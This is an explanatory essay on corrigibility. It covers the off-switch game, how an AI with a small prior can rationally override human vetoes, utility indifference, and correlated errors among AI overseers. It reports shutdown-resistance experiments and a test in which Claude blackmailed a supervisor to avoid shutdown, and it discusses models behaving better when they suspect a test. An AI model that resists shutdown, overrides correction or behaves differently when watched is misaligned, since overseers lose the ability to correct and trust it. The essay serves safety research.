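The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of sensor readings grows. With n readings, the bound on total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one reading and about four million times as many with ten.

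Like an ensemble of networks, this approach can detect unusual sensor readings but not a cause that the sensors miss. The controller asks for help in its first storm even if nobody gave any weight to the hypothesis that pumps fail in storms. But it has no reason to ask when a crack in the inlet seal affects none of its sensors. A mentor standing next to the pump might hear the air leaking in, but the theory doesn't allow for a mentor who acts on information that isn't in x.

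A mentor can keep an agent away from a danger without understanding it. Ebtekar and Cohen require only that the mentor know a safe action, and Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar. A technician who habitually replaces the inlet seal before every start prevents the flood without thinking about cracks. But if her habit is to start the pump whenever the tank runs low, without replacing the seal, an agent that learns to do as well as she does will flood the building about as soon as she would.

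## When a model discounts human correction

A technician who hears air leaking into the pump can order the controller to stop, even if none of its sensors can detect the leak. But if the controller treats the order as evidence of a fault instead of simply obeying it, and its prior gives a dangerous fault almost no probability, it will infer that the technician has probably made a mistake.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They point out that rational agents have a default incentive to resist, because an agent can rarely achieve its goal once someone has switched it off or changed the goal.

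### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed that a machine would accept correction if it was unsure what people want. In their model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know the utility U of the action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person stop it. If the person knows U and stops the robot exactly when U is negative, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

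$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

The first term is the robot's gain over switching itself off, and the second is its gain over acting at once. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot assigns nonzero probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the model's designers. A digital assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its owner, and gives equal probability to every value of the booking from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the owner approves, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

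However, the gain from waiting can be tiny. Suppose an action is worth +1 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, the machine gives "bad" a prior probability of b, and the person always knows which it is. Acting at once has an expected value of 1 − 11b and waiting has an expected value of 1 − b, so the gain is 10b. That is 0.5 if b is 5%, but only 0.00001 if b is one in a million. If b is zero, the machine gains nothing by waiting, and even the slightest penalty for asking is enough to make it act without asking.

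People also make mistakes. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to nothing and only the second term is left. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. The formula gives the same advice to a robot that is certain and wrong.

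A designer could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but then it would be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### One veto against a small prior

Suppose now that people veto 90% of bad actions and 5% of good ones. A veto is then 18 times as likely if the action is bad, which is 2.9 nats of evidence. With payoffs of +1 and −10, going ahead is worthwhile as long as the odds of "bad" are below one to ten. A machine therefore overrides a single veto if

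$$\frac{b}{1-b}\times 18<\frac1{10},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad b<\tfrac{1}{181}\approx 0.55\%$$

| Prior for "bad" | Probability after one veto | Independent vetoes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 1 |
| 1% | 15% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 2 |
| One in a million | 0.0018% | 4 |
| One in a billion | 0.0000018% | 7 |

If the prior of one in a million is accurate, the machine is right to go ahead, because nearly every veto it receives is a mistake. But if 5% of its proposals are actually bad, overriding a veto loses 4.4 points on average.

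Four vetoes from one overseer are much weaker evidence than four independent ones. If she has misread the plan, she will probably misread it again, so asking her three more times adds almost no evidence, and the machine's probability for "bad" stays near 0.0018%. Different overseers can also make the same mistake, for example if they all read the same faulty gauge. If every overseer would wrongly veto the same 1% of good actions, unanimous vetoes can never favour "bad" by more than 100 to one. A machine whose prior for "bad" is below about one in 1,000 would then override any number of people.

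When the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, further vetoes can make matters worse, because the machine has to treat each one as the overseer's error and so rates her as less reliable. Suppose it starts with an estimate that she wrongly vetoes 5% of good actions, held about as firmly as if it were based on 20 past cases. After she vetoes ten proposals in a row, the estimate rises to 37%. Another veto then multiplies the odds that an action is bad by about 2.5, down from 18, even for actions whose danger the machine can recognise.

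Neth gives a similar calculation for the hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90, it should book without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. He adds that an agent can value information without being willing to defer. The assistant never expects to do worse by listening to the owner and then deciding than by deciding at once, provided that listening is free and it expects to update correctly. But deferring means giving up the option to go ahead after a refusal. Neth's larger complaint is that designers hoped uncertainty would spare them from specifying people's preferences correctly, but they must now specify a prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

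### Preferences that the machine cannot represent

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and decides whether to follow each one. Every action has several numerical features, and the person's preferences are a set of weights on those features. The robot infers the weights from her orders and chooses the action that looks best. If its model is right and she sometimes makes mistakes, it does better on average than a robot that always obeys.

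The results change when the robot's list of features is wrong. If the list includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often than it would with the correct list, and it still learns to outperform a robot that follows every order. If features are missing, it obeys less than it should and can do worse than the fully obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

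The robot follows an order only if some set of weights makes that order the best choice. Suppose a pump has three speeds, and the robot's model includes only the water each speed delivers and the power it uses. Both rise in equal steps from one speed to the next, so no set of weights makes the middle speed better than both of the others. If an operator orders the middle speed because the fastest shakes the inlet seal and the slowest leaves the tank short, the robot can only treat the order as an error.

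Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their experiment. It then checks how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to choose the action the person ordered. If the match is poor, it keeps obeying. This protected the robot when features were missing and did not reduce its long-run performance when none were.

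Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the test depends on the rest of the world model. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. Suppose a programming error makes the system treat two actions as the same one. It sees the person take what looks like the same action every time, so it predicts her perfectly and passes the test. When the system itself acts, it always performs the worse of the two. If the better action was shutting down, the system will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

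Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe plan is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus instead of a minus, so the system calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. The system is still uncertain and still learns from the person's orders, but the risky plan is the best choice under every hypothesis it has. Half of the faulty systems, or 5% of all systems, therefore lose 50 points no matter what anyone tells them, which makes the expected value of the whole arrangement negative.

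As Carey acknowledges, the off-switch game theorem remains true, because it assumes that the prior and the reward function contain no such errors. *Human Control* (2023) proves a related result under conditions that include the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown and the system knowing what the person has observed. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The second condition fails for the technician who hears the leak, and she is useful because she has information that the system lacks.

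Carey would put the shutdown command in a small separate module, simple enough for engineers to verify. In his example, a system hard-coded to obey the command has an expected value of 0.9, because the operators can order the safe plan and then shut down any system that ignores them. The module has to work even if the prior and the reward function are wrong, and the rest of the system must have no incentive to interfere with it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

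### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a different objection, which applies even if people never make mistakes. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to two outcomes that people might want. A compromise would score 50 whichever one they want. People left to themselves would get 70, because they know which one they want. A machine that can only compromise or shut down will therefore shut down. But it may also be able to stay on, watch people until it knows what they want, and then pursue that. If this would score 90, the machine prefers it to shutting down. The machine can foresee this, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to accept shutdown even at the start.

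Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this as a limitation of their model, in which the off switch is the only source of information about what the person wants. Arbital argues that making the machine believe it can't learn from observation doesn't help. The machine defers only because it believes people's actions reflect what they want, and if that is true, it can learn by watching them.

Defenders of the approach reply that if the machine's prior includes what people really want, and the evidence can identify it, then the score of 90 is a real gain for those people and the machine is right to stay on. The argument is therefore mainly a warning about misspecification. A machine whose prior leaves out people's actual values will settle on the closest substitute, as in Berk's theorem, and will then have no more reason to defer than if its designers had given it that goal directly. I think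 the reply is logically sound but doesn't solve the practical problem, because nobody knows how to write a prior that is sure to include the right values.

A more modest defence is that machines may remain far from fully updated for a long time, and their uncertainty could be useful in the meantime. This is plausible for a machine that can't easily learn more without asking, but less reassuring for one that expects to learn quickly and has to decide now whether to allow a shutdown.

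Deference might also come from training rather than uncertainty about preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the system learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference during training could make corrigibility stable. Such a system doesn't need the right prior over human values, but its training must carry over to situations unlike those where it earned rewards.

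### Harm and the record of harm

Correction often reaches a learner through a record, such as an incident log. In their work on cautious guardrails, Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses about the label "harm" in such data. One is that the label appears when harm has occurred, and the other is that it appears when someone or something has recorded harm. The two hypotheses agree about everything else.

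As long as the recording works, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so the data never change the odds between them. In the same way, pulling lever A never changed the lever agent's belief about lever B.

If real harm takes ten more bits to describe than the log does, a universal prior favours "recorded" by about 1,000 to one. A million accurate entries would leave those odds unchanged, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

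An incorrect log entry can make the learner's mistake worse. Suppose the building floods, the learner's other sensors show the water, and the log entry reads "no harm". The data come from the recording process, so the entry is evidence against the hypothesis that the label tracks real harm. If the entry is 100 times as probable under "recorded", the odds in its favor rise to 100,000 to one. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect the learner to favor the intended meaning, even if every record so far has been correct.

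The cautious guardrail can still help, because it doesn't require choosing between the two hypotheses. If its cut-off α is small enough, both very probably stay in its set until the recording first fails. If interference with the log also counts as harm under the "occurred" hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first such act. But if the odds against the intended meaning are 1,000 to one, an α of 1% would exclude that meaning from the start.

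The same ambiguity affects vetoes. "People veto actions that are bad" and "people veto actions that look bad to them" make the same predictions until someone misjudges an action. A system that has learned the second hypothesis has no reason to avoid a harmful action that looks fine to people.

### An agent that never expects to be stopped

Some designers have used a zero prior on purpose. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would normally have a reason to take control of the detonator, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a related aim called *effective disbelief*, in which an agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen.

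Suppose a job is worth 100 if the agent finishes it and nothing if someone presses the stop button, and there is a 10% chance that someone will. Disabling the button would reduce that value by 1. An ordinary agent disables the button because doing so raises the expected value from 90 to 99. An agent that acts as if no one will ever press the button leaves it alone, because disabling it would lower the expected value from 100 to 99. When someone does press the button, a separate rule makes the agent stop.

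The prior has to be exactly zero for this to be reliable. An agent that gave the button press a probability of one in a billion would raise it sharply on seeing a supervisor reach for the button. No evidence can change a prior of zero, which is an advantage here. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Q-learning, a common learning method, has a milder version of this property. Q-learning agents behave as if they will always act optimally, so they disregard the possibility that someone will change their software.

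The known failure is that the agent doesn't prepare for being stopped. Suppose closing a drain valve costs 1 and would prevent 50 of damage if the pump stopped suddenly. With a 10% chance of a stop, closing the valve prevents 5 of expected damage, but this agent gives that no value. The agent also has no reason to give a stop button to programs it creates. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail on this last point and concluded that the problem was wide open.

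Carey also found utility indifference brittle. In one of his examples, the agent leaves its shutdown mechanism alone if avoiding it would bring a slight net loss, but not if avoiding it would bring a small benefit, because indifference gives the agent no positive reason to keep the mechanism.

A false belief about one event can also distort beliefs about others. Suppose a supervisor announces that she is about to press the button. The agent would normally assign a 1% chance that the wiring is broken and a 1% chance that she changes her mind. If a designer implements the disbelief by having the agent assume that no stop signal will arrive, those become the only explanations for the missing signal, and the probability of broken wiring rises to about 50%. The agent might then start repairing a circuit that works.

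Ebtekar and Cohen also give their golden-handcuffs agent a deliberately wrong prior, but theirs adds the possibility of very low rewards instead of removing a possibility.

### Shutdown experiments

Evidence about how real models respond to shutdown is limited. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, continued past that point in 88% to 95% of runs.

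Clearer instructions greatly reduced the models' resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when the prompt also explained how to comply.

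These results fit a simple account in which the models gave too much weight to "the user wants me to finish the task" and too little to "the user wants me to stop". The models responded quickly to a clearer prompt, which suggests that they gave the second hypothesis enough weight for new evidence to raise it. Thorstad points out that the task involved no serious harm and that one model accounted for most of the remaining problem, so he considers the experiment weak evidence about catastrophic cases. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model would accept correction when it had strong but mistaken reasons to think the person was wrong.

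### When a model suspects a test

A model can also discount a correction because it gives a high probability to the situation being artificial, as Gemini 3 did when it treated evidence about the date as a trick. Developers run many tests with invented companies, emails and emergencies, so a model that gives substantial probability to being in a test is often right. But if it leaves too little probability for the situation being real, it may discount a genuine correction.

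Thorstad describes a test from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment* also reports a version in which Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. A stated belief may not drive an action, but a difference this large is a reason to doubt that a model that behaves well in a test it recognises will also behave well elsewhere.

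OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Equal scores are harder to interpret if one model detects the tests more often, because it might behave worse than before in situations it doesn't identify as tests. The system card doesn't establish that this happened.

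An evaluator can learn much less from tests that the model recognises as tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of similar situations. But if the model recognised 900 of them, only the other 100 are direct evidence of what it does when it believes the stakes are real, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the evaluator has no direct evidence of this.

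A model that gives a high probability to being tested could in principle behave worse rather than better, though this is conjecture. For example, the earlier machine that receives a single veto might give only a 1% probability to the situation being real. It might count the +1 in full, perhaps as a score on the test, but count the −10 only if the harm is real. The expected harm of a bad action would then shrink from 10 to 0.1, and the machine would override the veto whenever its prior for "bad" was below 36%, instead of 0.55%. A model could behave this way in real use even if it accurately predicts which actions are dangerous.

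Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic and by studying records of ordinary use. They can also compare a model's behaviour across tests that it seems to recognise to different degrees. Telling a model that a situation is real isn't conclusive, since a test could include the same sentence.

### Overseers with the same blind spots

People can't check everything that AI systems do, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. The checks add little if both models leave out the same hypothesis.

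*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

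In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of model similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Agreement on multiple-choice questions is only indirect evidence about oversight. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and some answer keys contain mistakes, in which case two good models should agree on the "wrong" answer. Neither study shows how often a checker would miss a danger that another model had missed.

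Even a modest overlap in errors matters, though. Suppose a model misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a checker also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the checker misses half of the actions that the model missed, 5% get through. As with the ensembles described earlier, adding more checkers doesn't help with a danger that none of them considers. If ten checkers would all approve the same 2% of bad actions, their unanimous approval can lower the odds that an action is bad by at most a factor of 50. Ten independent checkers who each missed 10% would seem to lower those odds by a factor of billions.

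A developer can measure the overlap by collecting dangerous actions that the first model approved and counting how many the checker also approves. The checker's overall accuracy doesn't measure this overlap. If the first model leaves out the possibility that a pump fails mainly in storms, a checker that leaves out the same possibility will approve the same plan, even if it catches every other fault.
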